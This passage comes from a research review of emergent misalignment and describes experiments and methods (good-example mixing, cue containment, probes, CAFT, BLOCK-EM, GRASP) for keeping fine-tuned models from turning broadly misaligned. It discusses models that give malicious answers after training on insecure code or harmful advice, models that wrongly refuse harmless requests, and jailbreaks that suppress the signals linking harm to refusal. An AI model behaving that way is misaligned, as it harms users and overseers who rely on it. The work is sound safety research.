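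Format also affected how far misalignment spread. When Li and colleagues rewrote harmful advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing its substance, misalignment fell by about half on average. If good examples work best where misalignment would otherwise spread, they may need to match the bad examples in format as well as subject.

*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* identifies a region of a model's activations that predicts whether a set of good examples will prevent misalignment. Rewriting harmless examples so that they fell inside this region substantially reduced misalignment in Qwen models of two sizes. This suggests that closeness in the model's activations matters.

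#### Choosing examples that a misaligned model predicts badly

Kaczér and colleagues selected good examples in another way. They looked for answers that an aligned model found likely and misaligned models found unlikely. Each example's score was

*s* = (*L*₋ − *L*₊) / (*L*₊ + ε),

where *L*₊ is the aligned model's average loss per token on the answer, *L*₋ is the average over several misaligned models, and ε is a small constant that limits the scores of answers with unusually low loss. Ignoring ε, an answer with losses of 1.0 and 1.5 scores 0.5, while one with losses of 1.0 and 1.05 scores only 0.05.

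The researchers filtered out refusals because they made the trained models less coherent. They then added the highest-scoring remaining examples, in an amount equal to 5% of the harmful data. The table shows misaligned answers to general questions.

| Harmful data | No good examples | Random good examples | Selected good examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
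| Medical advice | 19.8% | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Models trained with the selected good examples kept about as much of the narrow bad behaviour as those trained without good examples. The selected examples did not have to share a subject with the harmful data, and the misaligned models used to choose them had been trained on other harmful datasets. The examples apparently worked because a generally misaligned model would predict their answers badly. Each figure comes from one training run, and the test questions did not include cues. Mai and Kaczér's later results show that a model can show little misalignment on questions without cues and still be highly misaligned.

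Kaczér and colleagues also point out that their general examples worked better than OpenAI's good examples from the harmful field. In OpenAI's experiments, misalignment appeared when a quarter of the advice in a single field was harmful. But good and bad medical advice can answer the same kinds of question, so the model can't tell from the question which kind of advice to give. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz and colleagues created an extreme case of this by replacing up to half of the bad answers under an inoculation prompt with good answers to the same requests. Bad behaviour under that prompt fell roughly in line with the share of bad answers that remained. The good examples changed how often the model behaved badly, but they couldn't teach it when to behave well because the requests were the same.

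#### Why studies of mixing disagree

The effect of ordinary good examples varies widely between studies. Mai and Kaczér added one good example for every five examples of bad medical advice, which reduced misalignment on uncued questions to 5.6%. Soligo and colleagues still saw broad misalignment with five good examples for every bad one. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on equal amounts of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, and it gave misaligned answers 28.5% of the time.

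Adapter size may be part of the reason. Epifano used a rank-1 adapter on a single layer, while Mai and Kaczér used rank-32 adapters throughout the model, which can represent a more complicated rule. The studies also used different good examples, test questions and model sizes.

*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* attributes much of the disagreement between results to the test questions. The standard questions are short, and lengthening them substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment. No single property of the good examples explained the conflicting results.

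### Repair may need less precise examples

Repairing a misaligned model by training it on good examples is a different problem from preventing the misalignment. A developer repairing a model normally wants it to lose the bad behaviour altogether, so the good examples don't have to show where that behaviour should stop.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* provides the strongest evidence that repair examples need not be close to the bad examples. The researchers combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), and paired good and bad answers for each of the 12 combinations. They trained a model on bad answers from one combination, then on good answers from one of the 12, and tested it on 240 prompts covering 29 subjects.

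Misalignment had spread mainly to prompts with the same task, but good answers from most cells reduced it to nearly zero, whichever task had caused it.

Epifano compared prevention and repair more directly. To test prevention, he changed a quarter or half of the bad medical answers before training.

| What happened to the selected bad answers | Misaligned answers, a quarter changed | Misaligned answers, half changed |
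|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 26.8% | 26.3% |
| Replaced with correct answers | 19.5% | 14.1% |

Deleting the examples barely improved on the original 28.5%, while correcting them helped considerably. Deleting a quarter and adding the same number of correct answers to new medical questions gave 23.1%. That was worse than correcting the answers to the original questions in the first three training runs, but a second set of three did not settle whether the difference was real. The corrections also improved the model's medical advice, so they reduced the bad behaviour overall rather than just confining it.

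When Epifano repaired an already misaligned model, correct answers to other medical questions worked as well as corrected answers to the original ones. Both reduced misalignment by about 12 percentage points more than the same amount of ordinary chat. This partly qualifies the result from the 12 cells, where every repair example was a good answer to the kind of prompt that had produced bad answers. Repair may not require matching questions, but some kinds of good data work faster than others.

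Further results in *An Emergent Mirage* suggest caution about apparent repairs. The fast recovery that depended on answer length also seemed to protect the model from further harmful training, but once the researchers matched the lengths, harmful training could misalign it again.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations. Misalignment nearly vanished on ordinary questions but remained at 0.41% with the coding prompt, about ten times the rate without it. That is far lower than the 22.3% or more that remained after mixing good and bad examples, so training on good examples afterwards seems to work better, at least when there are many of them. The 12-cell study found near-complete repair on a broad set of prompts, but cues from the original harmful examples might still have revealed some misalignment.

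### Cues can confine misalignment without good examples

Misalignment can stay within one context even without good examples in the training data. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) fine-tuned three models on harmful advice alone. Every training request ended with an instruction to put the answer between start and end tags. The table shows misaligned answers to general questions without and with that instruction.

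| Model | Medical advice | Financial advice | Sports advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% / 22.8% | 16.3% / 40.0% | 2.5% / 25.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% / 13.0% | 13.8% / 21.3% | 1.3% / 8.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% / 12.2% | 6.3% / 32.5% | 2.5% / 26.3% |

The medical models had never trained on a good answer, yet they gave almost no misaligned answers without the instruction. Adding good medical advice that lacked the instruction to the training data made little difference. The models then gave misaligned answers 0.2% to 0.5% of the time without the instruction and 11.8% to 21.8% of the time with it. Rewording the instruction roughly halved Qwen's misalignment but did not eliminate it, so the model had not merely memorised the exact wording.

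Harmful financial advice was harder to keep narrow. Saxena suggests this is because ideas such as risk and investment are too common in general text to separate easily from the harmful advice.

These results weaken the case that good examples keep bad behaviour narrow. A model can tie much of what it learns to a distinctive context, as it did with the irrelevant prompts in the previous section. Adding good examples only outside that context leaves the correlation between the context and the bad behaviour in place. Studies of near misses therefore need a comparison group trained on the same cues without the near misses.

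### What an experiment with code would need

The available experiments with code cover only some combinations of insecure code and malicious intent. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with chat, but included no examples of insecure code written without malicious intent, or of malicious intent with secure code. Betley and colleagues trained separate models on insecure code for class exercises and on unexplained insecure code. Mai and Kaczér could not usefully test ContextLift on insecure code because training Qwen2.5-7B on it caused little misalignment even without a defence.

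*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) comes closest to a direct contrast by comparing the gradients from unexplained insecure code with those from the class exercises. It concludes that the model responds to the intent implied by the request, not just to the code. However, it subtracts an average from the gradients before measuring their similarity. If that average covers both sets equally, the average gradients of the two sets must point in opposite directions after the subtraction, so opposition alone would be weak evidence. A difference in gradients also doesn't show what a model would learn from training on both sets together.

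Of the four cells, the one for malice without insecure code is hard to fill, because training a model to write answers like the false backup from the first section would give it more practice at malice. A developer could use them as the rejected answers in preference pairs, or leave them out at first. In the earlier two-weight example, adding the teacher's harmless request was enough to separate insecure code from malice.

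A simpler experiment could train one model on unexplained insecure code plus class exercises, and another on the same code plus an equal number of ordinary conversations. A third model could be trained on the code plus good answers to ordinary questions in a coding format, the context in which Dubiński and colleagues' models still misbehaved. GPT-4.1 would be a better choice than a small Qwen model because unexplained insecure code affects it much more.

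## Do the concepts come apart inside the model?

Language models often represent two correlated concepts separately even when they behave as if the two were the same. In such cases, near-miss training may only need to change which concept the behaviour depends on. Few experiments have measured both behaviour and internal separation, so there is little direct evidence on whether it does this. Methods that act directly on a model's internals have removed most misalignment without near-miss examples.

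### How to measure separation

Researchers usually represent a concept as a direction in the model's activations. A simple way to find the direction is to subtract the average activations for examples without the concept from the average for examples with it, as Soligo and colleagues did for misalignment. They can then compare two concepts by the cosine similarity of their directions.

The result depends on which examples the researcher uses. Suppose a model records insecure code in one coordinate and malicious intent in another, so the two are completely separate. With the example counts from the first section, the measured directions are:

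| Examples in each of "both" and "neither" | Examples in each of the other two cells | φ | Direction for insecure code | Direction for malice | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 0.6 | (1, 0.6) | (0.6, 1) | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |

The model is identical in all three rows, so researchers comparing models before and after training should measure the directions on the same balanced set of examples.

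Another tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from the model's activations. If its training examples come only from the "both" and "neither" cells, a probe for malice can succeed by detecting insecure code, so researchers need to test it on the two cells where only one of the concepts is present. They often score probes by AUC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a probe that scores every negative example above every positive one has an AUC of 0.

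Probes and cosine similarities describe a model's activations, but not how those activations affect its behaviour. To test that, researchers add or remove one concept's direction while the model runs and check whether behaviour related to the other concept changes.

### Why a successful probe is not enough

Suppose the same model's tendency to act maliciously is the average of its two separate coordinates.

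| Input | Activations | Probe for malice | Tendency to act maliciously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, malicious intent | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Insecure code only (the teacher's request) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Malicious intent only | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The probe classifies every cell correctly, but the teacher's request still gives the model a malicious tendency of 0.5, half that of the worst case. Removing the first coordinate from the request lowers the tendency to 0, which shows that this coordinate causes the problem. A probe can also fail to detect that training worked. If near-miss training changed the two output weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1), it would fix the behaviour without changing the activations or the probe's score.

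In real models too, the layers that change most during fine-tuning are often not the ones the answers depend on most. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) found this in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, after fine-tuning four models of up to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They measured how much each layer's attention patterns changed, meaning which earlier words the layer draws on. They also estimated which internal connections the answers depended on, by masking the key words in the input and calculating how the resulting change in each connection would affect the output. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers. The size of an internal change after near-miss training may therefore be a poor guide to how much it affects the model's answers.

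In the same experiments, training on one task tended to harm a dissimilar task more when both relied on the same components. Freezing the shared components during training recovered part of the lost performance.

### Truth and negation

Contrasting examples can reveal a separation between concepts that a narrower set of examples hides. Affirmative sentences about which country a city is in are true exactly when the city and country match. Negated sentences add the missing combinations, which are true sentences with a mismatched city and country and false sentences with a matching pair.

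| | City and country match | City and country don't match |
|---|---|---|
| True | "Paris is in France" | "Paris is not in Australia" |
| False | "Paris is not in France" | "Paris is in Australia" |

Earlier researchers had found that truth probes trained on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explained this by showing that true and false statements differ along two directions. One stands for truth in general, and the other reverses when the sentence is negated. In the table, the second direction corresponds to whether the city and country match. A lie detector that accounts for both directions was right 94% of the time.

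This example, with invented numbers, shows how a probe can go wrong. If the first coordinate is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second is 1.5 for a match and −1.5 for a mismatch, then the direction that separates true from false affirmative sentences is (1, 1.5).

| Statement | Activations | Score along (1, 1.5) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | (1, 1.5) | 3.25 | 1 |
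| False, affirmative | (−1, −1.5) | −3.25 | −1 |
| True, negated | (1, −1.5) | −1.25 | 1 |
| False, negated | (−1, 1.5) | 1.25 | −1 |

The direction learned from affirmative sentences gets every negated one backwards, while the general direction gets all four right.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) measured truth directions in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. A general direction, computed from both kinds, had an AUC of 0.954 on the negated ones.

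Vicidomini also looked for the main direction of difference across a mix of affirmative and negated true–false pairs, without labeling which were which. The result closely matched the direction that reverses under negation (cosine similarity 0.96) but barely matched the direction for general truth (0.16). Near-miss pairs can therefore isolate the wrong concept. Changing "France" to "Australia" alters only one word, but it changes both whether the sentence is true and whether the names match, and the method found the larger change instead of the intended one.

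Whether a study finds the concepts entangled or separate also depends on which layer it examines. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements got the negated ones almost entirely backwards, but in the middle layers they classified both kinds well. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction explained about 10%. By layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, the two explained about the same amount, and after that the general direction explained more. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction account describes a stage in the model's processing.

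A probe's failure doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that truth probes worked across many kinds of statement but were close to guessing, with an AUC of about 0.55, on lies told to agree with the user. But it also reports that a single probe could handle every kind of statement when its training data covered them all. In all of this work, the contrasting examples trained only the probes, and the models already held the distinction.

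### Harm and refusal

The same is partly true of over-refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, sorted requests into four groups by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. They then compared the activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn.

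At the end of the request, the activations grouped mainly by harm. Harmless requests that the model later refused were closer to other harmless requests. At the end of the prompt, the activations grouped by refusal, so those same requests were closer to the harmful ones that the model refused.

This grouping could also occur if the model's assessment of what is harmful changes between the two points. To rule this out, the researchers added a question to each harmless request, "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Shifting the activations along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Shifting them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", although the same shift makes a model refuse ordinary requests. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on how it represented their harm.

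These results suggest that in many false refusals, the model represents the difference between harmless and harmful requests but doesn't act on it. If so, near misses would mostly need to teach it to base refusals on that difference, and a few hundred examples might well be enough, as they were in some of the experiments on over-refusal.

Two sets of activations can be similar overall because they share many features, yet still be easy to separate along the direction in which they differ. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but the sign of the second coordinate tells them apart perfectly. A model may therefore separate the concepts despite two findings that seem to suggest otherwise. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025), the activations of wrongly refused requests were more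 similar to those of malicious requests than the activations of ordinary requests were. Xue and colleagues found that models were more likely to refuse harmless requests whose activations were close to those of phrases they had learned to refuse.

Separating concepts further isn't always better. According to *HARC* (2026), jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) exploit the separation between harm and refusal by suppressing these signals. *HARC*'s training method ties the model's internal directions for harm and refusal together. A safe model should keep refusal closely connected to harm but separate from alarming words.

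### When the measuring tool merges the concepts

Sparse autoencoders, which OpenAI used to find the "misaligned persona" feature, can make separate concepts look like one. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that when an autoencoder has too few features to cover every concept in the model, it mixes correlated concepts together.

The reason is that a mixture can reconstruct the activations better. Suppose an autoencoder has room for only one feature. Concept A appears alone in 30% of inputs and together with concept B in another 10%. Each concept has strength 1 when present, and their directions are at right angles. If the feature points at A, it misses B in 10% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.10. Tilting the feature 17 degrees towards B slightly worsens the reconstruction of A alone but greatly improves that of A and B together, reducing the average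 error to 0.07. Training therefore favours the tilted feature, even though the model represents A and B in separate directions.

If two concepts tend not to occur together, the autoencoder instead mixes a negative amount of one into its feature for the other. In these toy examples, an autoencoder with enough features learned the correlated concepts correctly, but real language models probably contain more concepts than any autoencoder has features. Chanin and colleagues tested for mixing in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model by adding 64 features to a trained autoencoder and measuring how far the existing ones shifted in the new features' directions. Mixing fell sharply as the number of features grew from 128 to 65,536, but never reached zero.

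A persona feature may therefore include parts of other concepts that often accompany the persona, and two concepts that share a feature may still be separate in the model. Near misses can help check this. For example, *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses counterfactual text pairs to test how well its method extracts individual concepts.

### Separating the concepts directly

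Developers may not need near misses if they can find the unwanted concept inside the model. Three recent methods try to stop fine-tuning from strengthening that concept. Near misses are worth collecting only if they reduce misalignment as much as these methods do, or cost less.

#### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. The developer finds candidate directions in the model's activations, using either a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis, which picks out the main directions of variation, and then identifies those that represent the unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, CAFT removes each of these directions by replacing the activation vector *h* with *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*, where *v* is the direction, scaled to length 1. The model can't use the concept to fit the training data, so training is less likely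 to strengthen it.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) gives results for a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained on insecure code. CAFT with principal components cut misaligned answers from 4.0% to 0.5%, but it also reduced the behaviour being trained, writing insecure code on new coding tasks, from 93.9% to 84.8%. With a sparse autoencoder, the figures were 2.4% and 87.3%. The original model wrote insecure code 39.9% of the time, so the principal-component version lost about a sixth of the increase from training.

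Finding the directions takes work for each new model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) notes that CAFT was tested on only two models and requires a sparse autoencoder for each model and a person to interpret the features.

#### BLOCK-EM

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, choose the features by experiment. Their method needs a sparse autoencoder, a misaligned copy of the model and 44 test prompts, and it has three stages:

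1. Find the features whose average activation differs most between the original model and the misaligned copy.
2. Keep those that cause misalignment when strengthened in the original model and reduce it when reversed in the misaligned copy.
3. Rank the remaining features by how much they change behaviour without making too many answers incoherent, and keep the best 20.

Fine-tuning then starts again from the original model with an added penalty. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is max(0, *z* − *z*₀)², where *z* is the feature's current activation and *z*₀ is its activation in the original model on the same text. If *z*₀ is 0.5, an increase to 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.09, and a decrease to 0.3 gives none. Features that fall with misalignment are penalized for decreases instead.

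Without the penalty, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on bad financial advice gave misaligned answers to 40% of general prompts. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%, and a very strong one to 2.8%, although 12% of answers were then incoherent. Freezing all the layers after the one with the penalty worked better. Misalignment fell from 38% to 3%, with little extra incoherence.

Penalising the features found with financial advice also reduced misalignment from six other kinds of harmful training data. Averaged over those six, misalignment fell by 93%, incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the trained behaviour fell by 4.1% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. Penalising random features, or features chosen only because they had changed a lot, had little or only partial effect. This agrees with Li, Sen and colleagues' finding that the size of an internal change is a poor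 guide to its importance.

The misalignment gradually returned over more epochs of training. To find out why, Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the activations at the penalised layer with those of the original model, which eliminated the misalignment. The harmful signal was therefore still passing through that layer, probably in features the penalty didn't cover. They then searched the retrained model and found new features that could cause misalignment. Penalising these as well kept misalignment lower.

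#### GRASP

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' method, GRASP, needs no labels, autoencoder or extra examples. It assumes that the unwanted concept is the same in every training example while the task varies. In insecure code, for instance, the flaws differ but the hidden malice behind them is the same. The malice's effects on the weights should then add up in one direction, while the flaws' effects should spread over many.

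The method first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way. For each LoRA adapter, it finds the largest single component of the weight change, described by two vectors of length 1: an input pattern *v* that the layer responds to, and an output pattern *u* that it produces. It then discards the fine-tuned weights and starts again, this time changing each gradient *g* to

*g*′ = *g* − (*u*ᵀ*gv*) *uv*ᵀ.

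The term in brackets measures how much of the gradient would strengthen the link from *v* to *u*, and the formula subtracts only that part. Suppose *u* and *v* are both (1, 0), and the gradient has rows (3, 1) and (2, 4). The term in brackets is 3, so the new gradient has rows (0, 1) and (2, 4).

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions and with enough examples, *u* and *v* match the true patterns closely. The product of the two cosine similarities is at least 1 − 2/(*k*√*r*), where *k* is how many times stronger the unwanted signal is than the task signal and *r* is the number of directions the task is spread over. With *k* = 5 and *r* = 16, the product is at least 0.9. If the task is simple or the unwanted signal is weak, the bound can be too low to guarantee a close match.

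CAFT deletes the concept from the activations during training, even though the original model may need it for the task. For example, a model that reviews code for hidden backdoors has to represent malice. GRASP instead leaves the concept and its existing uses in place and stops training from adding new reliance on it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe the target as the spurious correlation in the data rather than the concept itself.

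Research on image generators supports their concern about deleting concepts. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) proved that thoroughly erasing a concept must damage others whose activations overlap with it, and that the minimum damage grows in proportion to the overlap. None of the 13 methods the paper tested both erased a concept thoroughly and preserved related concepts. The most thorough method damaged related concepts more when it erased "dog", which overlaps heavily with them, than when it erased "castle", which overlaps little.

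#### How the methods compare

| Method | What it needs | Training data | Misaligned answers | Trained behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAFT, principal components | Labelled directions | Insecure code | 4.0% → 0.5% | 93.9% → 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | Autoencoder, labelled features | Insecure code | 4.0% → 2.4% | 93.9% → 87.3% |
| BLOCK-EM | Autoencoder, misaligned copy, test prompts | Six kinds of harmful data | Down 93% | Down 4.1% |
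| GRASP | One ordinary fine-tuned copy | Insecure code | 4.0% → 0.0% | 93.9% → 92.3% |
| GRASP | One ordinary fine-tuned copy | Bad medical advice | 2.7% → 0.5% | 2.28 → 2.28 (out of 5) |

The CAFT figures appear to come from the original paper, so differences in set-up may explain part of GRASP's lead. On the medical data, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also tried deleting the same direction from the activations of an already fine-tuned model. This cut misalignment to 0.3%, but the score for the trained behaviour fell to 1.18 and the model refused 65 of 800 general prompts.

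They then tested GRASP on a less artificial problem. They fine-tuned a small model on financial advice from Reddit, 70% of it from posts classified as right-leaning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of right-leaning answers on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, while fine-tuning with GRASP raised it to only 0.397. Both lowered the score for the financial content of the answers, from 1.69 out of 5 to 0.99 with GRASP and 0.77 without it.

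GRASP blocks whatever the examples most strongly have in common. If that were a tone or format the developer wanted, GRASP would suppress it unless someone inspected the direction first. Near misses let the developer specify which correlation to break. Blocking a persona can also fail. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from a persona during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misalignment rose.

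The main results for BLOCK-EM and GRASP come from general questions that don't resemble the training data. Inoculation prompts and mixed data also looked successful on such questions until researchers added cues. A fair comparison with near-miss examples would also test every method with cues.

### What near-miss training changes inside

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* comes closest to measuring both outcomes. Its method, Discernment via Contrastive Refinement, reduced both gradient similarity and over-refusal. But the paper measured gradient similarity on only 25 requests of each kind. The researchers also did not intervene on either concept, so the results don't establish that the separation caused the change in behaviour.

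A later method combines this approach with one like GRASP's. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) stops the training updates for wrongly refused requests from following the main directions of refusal. It also uses a contrastive loss to push the activations of these requests away from those of harmful ones. The reasoning is that controlling the updates alone doesn't determine where the activations of the two kinds of request end up. The method applies the loss at the final layer, which directly determines the next token. But in BLOCK-EM's experiments on misalignment, a penalty at the final layer worked much less well than one in the middle of the network, so the best place to separate concepts may depend on the problem.

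Other evidence is less direct. The study of interleaving found a region of activations that predicts whether good examples will prevent misalignment. This shows which examples work, but not what they change inside the model. In Träuble and colleagues' image experiments, one model handled new combinations of size and viewing angle even though it still mixed the two internally, so a model can behave well on unfamiliar cases without representing the concepts separately.

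To test this with insecure code, a researcher could fine-tune one copy of a model on unexplained insecure code and another on the same code plus class exercises. The researcher could train a malice probe on conversations without code, then test it in both copies and the original model on all four combinations of secure or insecure code and malicious or harmless intent. Next, the researcher could add the insecure-code direction to each model's activations and count malicious answers to ordinary questions, with and without a mention of a class. If the class exercises had separated the concepts, adding the direction should produce more malicious answers from the first copy than from the second. If that difference disappeared whenever a question mentioned a class, the second copy would have learned a cue.
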